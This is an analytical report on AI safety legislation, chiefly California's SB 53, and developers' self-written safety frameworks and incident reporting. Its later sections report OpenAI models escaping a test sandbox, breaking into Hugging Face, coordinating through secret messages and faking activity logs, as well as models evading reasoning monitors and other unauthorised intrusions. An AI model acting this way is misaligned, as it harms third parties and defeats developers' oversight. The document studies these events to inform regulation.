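The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have helped people who sued over harm from AI under national fault-based rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Without that presumption, claimants have to prove the link themselves, which is difficult when they can't see how the system works. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal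 because it foresaw no agreement.

A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, still gives Europeans a route to compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It only partly replaces the withdrawn proposal, because it covers fewer kinds of harm and requires claimants to show a defect.

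### Whether the cuts gutted the laws

In the table below, "verification" covers anything that helps outsiders or officials detect a breach, and "penalty" covers legal consequences, including injunctions and liability.

| Measure | Provision removed or weakened | What remained | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, compared with SB 53 | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Duty to follow the developer's own framework | Substantive duty |
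| SB 1047, compared with SB 53 | Ability to shut a model down fully | Nothing | Substantive duty |
| SB 1047, compared with SB 53 | Outside audits | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part in assessments | Verification |
| SB 1047, compared with SB 53 | Fines of 10% to 30% of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | Penalty |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Audits from 2030 | Nothing | Verification |
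| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Published assessments of internal use | Confidential summaries for the state | Verification |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection for some employees | Verification |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous breaches | $1 million | Penalty |
| RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Release ban and duty to put safeguards in place | Duty to follow the developer's own framework | Substantive duty |
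| RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Official access to unredacted protocols | Duty to keep the unredacted version for five years | Verification |
| RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Fines of $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | Penalty |
| RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Injunctions | No mention in the section on violations | Penalty |
| EU code, drafts to final | Compulsory assessment of large-scale discrimination | Providers decide whether it is a systemic risk | Substantive duty |
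| AI Liability Directive | Easier proof for people suing over harm | Product liability for defective software | Penalty |

Between July and September, amendments to SB 53 mainly removed independent verification. This matters because a duty to follow a framework is hard to enforce if nobody independent checks compliance. But the July text already had no limit on releasing dangerous models, so the claim that amendments gutted the bill is too strong. The claim is much fairer to the RAISE Act, which originally prohibited some releases and now prohibits none on grounds of danger.

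Defenders of the cuts reply that no law would have been enacted without them. The evidence supports them on the release ban, since two legislatures passed one and neither governor would accept it. The argument is weaker for the audits, because SB 53 passed easily, by 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, and Newsom never had to decide on a version that required them. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

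Some of the removed duties were also vague. Under the original RAISE Act, a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess what a court might later call an unreasonable risk, for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Courts often apply standards of reasonableness, but usually to an accident that has already happened and with many earlier cases to compare. Still, vagueness is as much a reason to define a term as to delete it. Hochul's amendments set up an office with the power to write rules, and legislators could have told it to define unreasonable risk.

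The argument that audits were premature has a similar weakness. AI auditing lacks agreed standards, and auditors often struggle to get access to models, but the committee had already allowed for this by delaying the audit requirement until 2030. It also argued that a legal requirement would help create the missing market for audits.

The loss of SB 1047's shutdown requirement may matter less than it seems. The requirement applied to models under the developer's control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government's order arrived, so at least one leading company could already cut off public access quickly. SB 1047 would also have required developers to have the shutdown capability before training began.

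A bill's first draft is partly a bargaining position, so counting deletions from the most ambitious version overstates the loss. This is a reasonable point about SB 53, because the committee added the audits and the $10 million ceiling only in July, and the final law is far more demanding than the bill of early 2025. Nobody involved has said that those provisions were meant to be traded away, though they may have served that purpose. The point applies poorly to the RAISE Act, whose release ban had passed both houses. Under the version that takes effect in January 2027, a developer that wants to release a dangerous model in New York only has to check whether its own framework allows it.

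## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer, so how much the law requires of a company depends on the wording the company chooses and how easily it can change that wording later. New York copied this arrangement, and the same will be true there from January 2027.

### How the framework duty works

A large developer must publish its framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

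1. following national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
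7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight.

The law requires a company to describe its "approaches". It has to explain how it uses outside assessors, for example, but a company that admitted to using them rarely would arguably have complied. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* describes what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions". This is a little unfair, because the attorney general can sue a company for acting against its published intentions.

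The company must review its framework every year but has to update it only "as appropriate". It must publish a justification for any material change, but nobody has to approve that justification, even if the change weakens the framework. The company has 30 days after making the change to publish it, so it could conceivably relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule weeks later. The attorney general might reply that the published version applies until the company replaces it, but the statute doesn't settle this.

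The transparency report that a large developer publishes with each new model must cover the results of its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Its system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model, can serve as the report. The duty covers assessments made "pursuant to" the framework, so a company whose framework promises few assessments will have little to report. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why.

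Developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that the law does not specify what the summaries should contain. They suggest including, for example, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

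### Vague and specific promises

Suppose two companies plan to release identical models, each of which can solve 30 of the 100 weapon-related tasks in a test. In its framework, Company A promises "appropriate mitigations" for any model that could help someone build a weapon. Company B's framework names the test and commits the company not to release a model that solves more than 20 of the tasks until a filter blocks at least 95% of attempts at misuse in testing.

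| What the company does before release | Company A: "appropriate mitigations" | Company B: threshold and required filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no tests at all | Possibly a breach | Breach |
| Tests the model but adds no filter | Probably a breach, if A has no other safeguards | Breach |
| Adds a filter that blocks 80% of attempts | Very hard to prove a breach | Breach |
| Adds a filter that blocks 96% of attempts | No breach | No breach |
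| Lowers the 95% requirement to 80%, then adds the 80% filter | No change needed | Probably no breach, if B publishes and justifies the change |

Company A can break its promise only by doing almost nothing. If A uses the 80% filter, the attorney general would need experts to testify that the filter was not "appropriate", and A would bring its own experts. Against Company B, the attorney general needs only two numbers, which B may well have published. B therefore faces more legal risk than A for the same conduct, even though its promise is more useful. A cautious lawyer would advise B to move its numbers into a document that the law does not cover.

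Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two safety documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their promises.

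OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in late May and stated that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document resembles Company A's framework in its most important passage. It describes three tiers of hacking ability in some detail, but promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" and ties no particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but decides for itself what is acceptable. It makes firmer commitments to test models before deployment and to document why it considers their risks acceptable. If it had no such document for a model, the attorney general could prove a breach with access to the company's records.

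A precise rule does not guarantee that a developer will follow it either. In August 2025, before SB 53 existed, xAI published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see the conflict because both numbers were public. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, but a company with a numerical limit has a reason to aim just below it.

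### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as OpenAI's first with "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning roughly that it could automate serious attacks or the discovery of exploitable flaws. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a High model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

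OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for customers who often used risky functions. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The group said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model rated High, and that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

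OpenAI had already addressed this argument in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant High capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was "confident" it complied with SB 53.

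The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because its less advanced predecessor already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

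OpenAI's system card partly supports its critics. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet it treated that capability as absent. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it treated the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. The card also reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis, which is not reassuring, though it does not prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense. The company also conceded that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact, which fell short of what an adequate safeguard would need. So if the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI had more or less admitted that it lacked them.

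The case therefore depends on how to read one phrase. SB 53 doesn't specify who decides what an ambiguous framework means. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI here, but a framework is not a contract and the penalty is a fine. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, before the complaint, which helps its case. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

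In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale internal use.

Google had a similar argument over wording in February. In its framework, it promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A score that more than doubled seems to be a material increase, but Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running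 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later with its own model card.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second complaint about OpenAI, concerning the new legal framework. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework has four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project read the framework as a promise to rate every new model from one to three in each category. OpenAI had published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

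OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework rather than the legal framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the legal framework only explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The framework's text does not fully support either side. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it does not promise to assign one to every model. Elsewhere it says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk. It promises to document its assessment results in the report that SB 53 requires, but not to publish the tier itself. Forlini also reports that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework does not list mitigations by tier.

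The complaint is stronger for some categories than for others. The framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls OpenAI's approach exploratory, so there was no rating to give. For hacking, the omission looks like a matter of labels. Tier 2's definition repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 is close to Critical, so an informed reader could work out Astra's tier.

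The serious gap is loss of control, which the Midas Project points out the Preparedness Framework does not assess, so the ratings OpenAI published cannot replace the missing ones. In the legal framework, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It defines three tiers for them but warns that most of this is exploratory and may change. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.

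OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the evasion was reliable enough to count, and publish that decision.

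SB 53 counts evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, so if OpenAI assessed that risk under its framework, it had to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it didn't assess the risk, its statement that it estimates these risks looks wrong. OpenAI's best argument is probably that the findings on monitoring are the summary, since the law prescribes no format. A court might accept that. If it didn't, and counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

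### Dropping the promise to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced safety procedures.

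Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the changes reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive was blunter, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

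Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered a better argument. He argued that a rule that would force a ruinous slowdown once a model crosses a threshold creates "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But a company that grades its own tests might well make them, and the strict rule would then make its safety reports less honest. The objection applies to any threshold that a developer both sets and measures, including Company B's. It supports having someone else run the tests at least as much as it supports dropping the pause.

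Many outsiders took the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider company safety commitments worthless. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four more versions between April and 8 July, as many as the company issued from September 2023 to May 2025. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but it makes any single version less useful as a promise.

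The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines. Some had made their commitments conditional on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute noted that the companies were retreating while publicly calling for a pause. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has a stake in the finding, but Anthropic's own documents confirm the part about Anthropic. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but does not promise to pause development.

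Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as evidence that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and the legislature had presented mandatory reporting as a remedy for uneven voluntary practice. But the law gave Anthropic no reason to keep the pledge, which was in its voluntary policy and not in the framework it had written for the state. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification, and it published both anyway.

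The companies' explanation also supports the case for binding law. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor. If they are right, a law that lets each company write its own rules cannot solve the problem, because a company that writes a strict rule is still at a disadvantage to competitors with looser ones.

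### The case for letting developers write the rules

Defenders of SB 53 argue that it would be hard to write anything better. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) writes that governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Ziosi treats disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and adds that AI companies hold much of the technical expertise needed to design safety practices. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the lack of prescription is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

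This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies be vague, since a company can revise a specific rule as easily as a vague one. Ziosi treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. But SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules about what frameworks contain, so the state would have to rely on persuasion, lawsuits or a new statute.

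The legislature's findings in California's AI safety law mention "due care" as something that collective safety will partly depend on, but none of the sections that impose duties requires it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore overstates the law when it credits it with creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". Its description of the yearly reviews and regular summaries as a continuing feedback loop is more accurate. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, still defends it as "meaningful and impactful" in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

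The law has made some promises enforceable. In 2025, xAI could exceed its own limit and face only criticism. Since January 2026, a company that did the same would risk a lawsuit if the limit was in its legal framework. Both complaints against OpenAI relied on the duty to comply, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public each time.

There is also evidence that a specific rule can change what a developer does. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (Park) reports that the company slowed its research and strengthened security before any release. The delay was short, as GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the release of a newer Astra model because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within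 its authorised scope (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

Delaying or cancelling a model is expensive, so these decisions are hard to dismiss as paperwork. But it is hard to attribute them to SB 53. The Critical threshold that slowed Astra comes from the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document that OpenAI maintains alongside the one required by law, and the company had just had a very public security failure in July. The voluntary document, which names a threshold, seems to have had more effect here than the legal one.

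Governments could also have standards written by someone other than legislators or the companies being audited. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. No such body exists for frontier AI. Without one, outside audits may not help much. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is so easy to meet.

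## Which incidents must be reported

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, but the legislature decided which incidents they must report, so a company can't weaken that duty by revising its framework. The duty therefore meets the first test of a binding rule, that someone other than the developer sets the standard. How much the duty requires depends on what counts as an incident. In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI's models gave state officials a real case to judge.

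### The four kinds of incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
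4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a developer does not have to report the theft of its model weights if nobody is hurt. If a model escapes the developer's control and destroys data, the developer has to report it only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

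A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES includes the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reasons it qualifies. The developer also states whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so an incident can count even if the model isn't on sale.

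Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES will produce an anonymised, combined summary of the reports each year.

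### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

According to KQED, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own testing.

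OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack. Pho (2026) summarised their findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own towards a goal) found a message board that agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

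On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had therefore disclosed its part in the attack even though, as Cal OES understood the law, SB 53 did not require it to.

### Whether the attack met the definition

Cal OES was clearly right about most of the definition. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the clauses on model weights and loss of control do not apply. The attack resembled a catastrophic risk in kind, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight by models that had evaded their developer's control, but it was far too small. If it cost Hugging Face $5 million, that would be 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold, and even 200 such attacks would not reach the threshold if each was a separate incident.

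The clause on deception is harder to rule out. It contains several conditions, and there is something to say on both sides of each.

| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | Agents faked parts of their logs | Agents may have hidden messages without meaning to mislead OpenAI |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Developers use logs to monitor their models | Agents may have faked logs to do better on the test |
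| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | The test measured hacking | OpenAI had removed safeguards, and hacking often involves concealment |
| The manner showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents took part in a real attack that nobody had ordered | The damage was far below the catastrophic level |

SB 53's exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls. It would cover a test in which researchers ask a model to hide from a monitor to see whether it can. OpenAI asked the models to hack, but as KQED pointed out, nobody had told them to leave their environment or break into another company.

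The exclusion probably doesn't apply to the faked logs. OpenAI could argue that it had deliberately brought out the models' full hacking ability, and that a capable hacker covers its tracks. But a hacking test would normally require a model to hide from the target, not from the people running the test. And if the exclusion covered anything that happened during any evaluation, a developer would rarely have to report deception by an unreleased model, because so much of what those models do happens in tests.

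Cal OES has a stronger case on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with. Someone could reasonably conclude that because agents were able to organise an attack on one company, a much more damaging attack is more likely than people had thought. Someone else could object that these agents had their safeguards switched off and did limited damage, so their behaviour shows little about a disaster on the scale the law describes. The text allows both conclusions, and Snow's answer made the matter sound more settled than it was.

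Snow may also not have known about the faked logs, because METR and Redwood published their report later in August. But Cal OES did not change its position when Mission Local asked about the attack in September.

The deadline would also have been a problem, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity included reportable deception, and OpenAI recognised it by the end of the month, its report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether either condition was met. The company limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded.

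### What other rules would have required

An earlier version of SB 53 defined reportable incidents more broadly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill, shows that loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. A break-in that a company had to investigate and repair would probably have met that test. Deception counted even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs alone might have been enough. The theft of model weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt.

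Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the attorney general, who was to receive the reports under that version. There were two separate grounds for reporting it, and the exclusion for evaluations could have affected only one. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says the bill's last amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury and made the cuts to audits and penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included the narrower wording in its September analysis.

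Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it offered several "pathways" to a report. The final text of the vetoed bill largely supports him. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both fit the attack. The bill did not require an incident to involve deception, and it made no exception for evaluations.

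OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of critical harm had not demonstrably increased. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain causes, and comparably grave harms. So Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain, and it depends on much the same judgement about risk as the deception clause in SB 53. He was running for Congress when he made the claim, which gave him a reason to present his vetoed bill favourably.

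New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, a fifth of the time California allows. The act was not yet in force in July, and once it is, it may make little difference to whether a similar attack must be reported. It follows California's law so closely that an event outside California's definition will probably fall outside New York's too.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. One death counts as serious, as do serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The break-in might qualify as serious harm to property, and also as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents took personal data. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken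 data about customers or partners. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not yet cover its unreleased model, though that argument would not have applied to a model already on the European market.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Cal OES says no; the deception clause leaves room for doubt | 15 days |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Probably | 15 days |
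| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Quite likely, if the attack increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not, if officials follow Cal OES's reading | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, depending on the damage and the data taken | Without undue delay |

### The case for a narrow definition

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend companies to report "every cybersecurity incident" that involves an AI developer. This is sensible, because AI companies suffer the same phishing and stolen passwords as other businesses, and their models often misbehave in tests without affecting anyone. If developers had to report all of it, officials could easily miss an important report. Ziosi writes that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort and prioritise information about incidents, but argues that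 the state must also make sure it receives enough information about serious ones.

But the reply doesn't justify exempting this attack. OpenAI's models broke into another company without permission, which is not an ordinary cybersecurity incident. California already requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, as KQED pointed out, but it had no similar rule for developers whose models did the hacking. A legislature could require developers to report unauthorised attacks on outsiders without making them report every failed test.

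Defenders of SB 53 could add that voluntary disclosure worked in this case. OpenAI told the public far more than the law would have required, since a report to Cal OES would have been short and confidential. It also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But mandatory reporting matters more when a company would prefer to stay silent. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May.

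Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Other developers may have had similar incidents without announcing them. Because the definition is narrow, a low number of reports to Cal OES would not show that such events are rare. The state's first yearly summary could leave out the Hugging Face attack.

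Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### OpenAI's request for a wider law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

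OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

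This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury or $1 billion in damage, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attempts. But the definition covers only harm to third parties, and the earliest warning a developer gets may be deception within its own systems. If agents faked their logs and never left OpenAI's systems, the company would still have to report this only if it met the existing deception clause, including the requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

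OpenAI had its own reasons to make the request. It had already disclosed the attack, so a duty to report similar ones would add little to its burden and would bind competitors that had disclosed less. Supporting a limited amendment might also have helped it avoid something stricter. Still, OpenAI had just benefited from the gap it was asking the state to close, which makes it harder to argue that a wider duty would be unworkable.

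### California's response

The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, and California does not appear to have amended SB 53 in that time. Lawmakers passed dozens of other bills on AI and privacy on the last day, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those bills included a framework for independent AI auditing, which Newsom signed, and rules on children's safety and employers' use of automated systems.

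The state pursued OpenAI by other means. The attorney general opened an investigation and issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and California sued the company in November. Newsom's office at first defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety proposals. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch".

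Lawmakers returned to the subject at an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature reconvened, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks, as SB 1047 would have allowed.

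Newsom released his administration's recommendations on 18 November. They call for expanded incident reporting and independent testing throughout training and release, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, called the recommendations a starting point and promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting", among other measures.

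"Full" could mean anything from OpenAI's amendment to a duty to report every escape from a test environment. The most important details will be whether the duty to report still depends on injury or catastrophic risk, whether evaluations remain partly exempt, and whether anything is made public.

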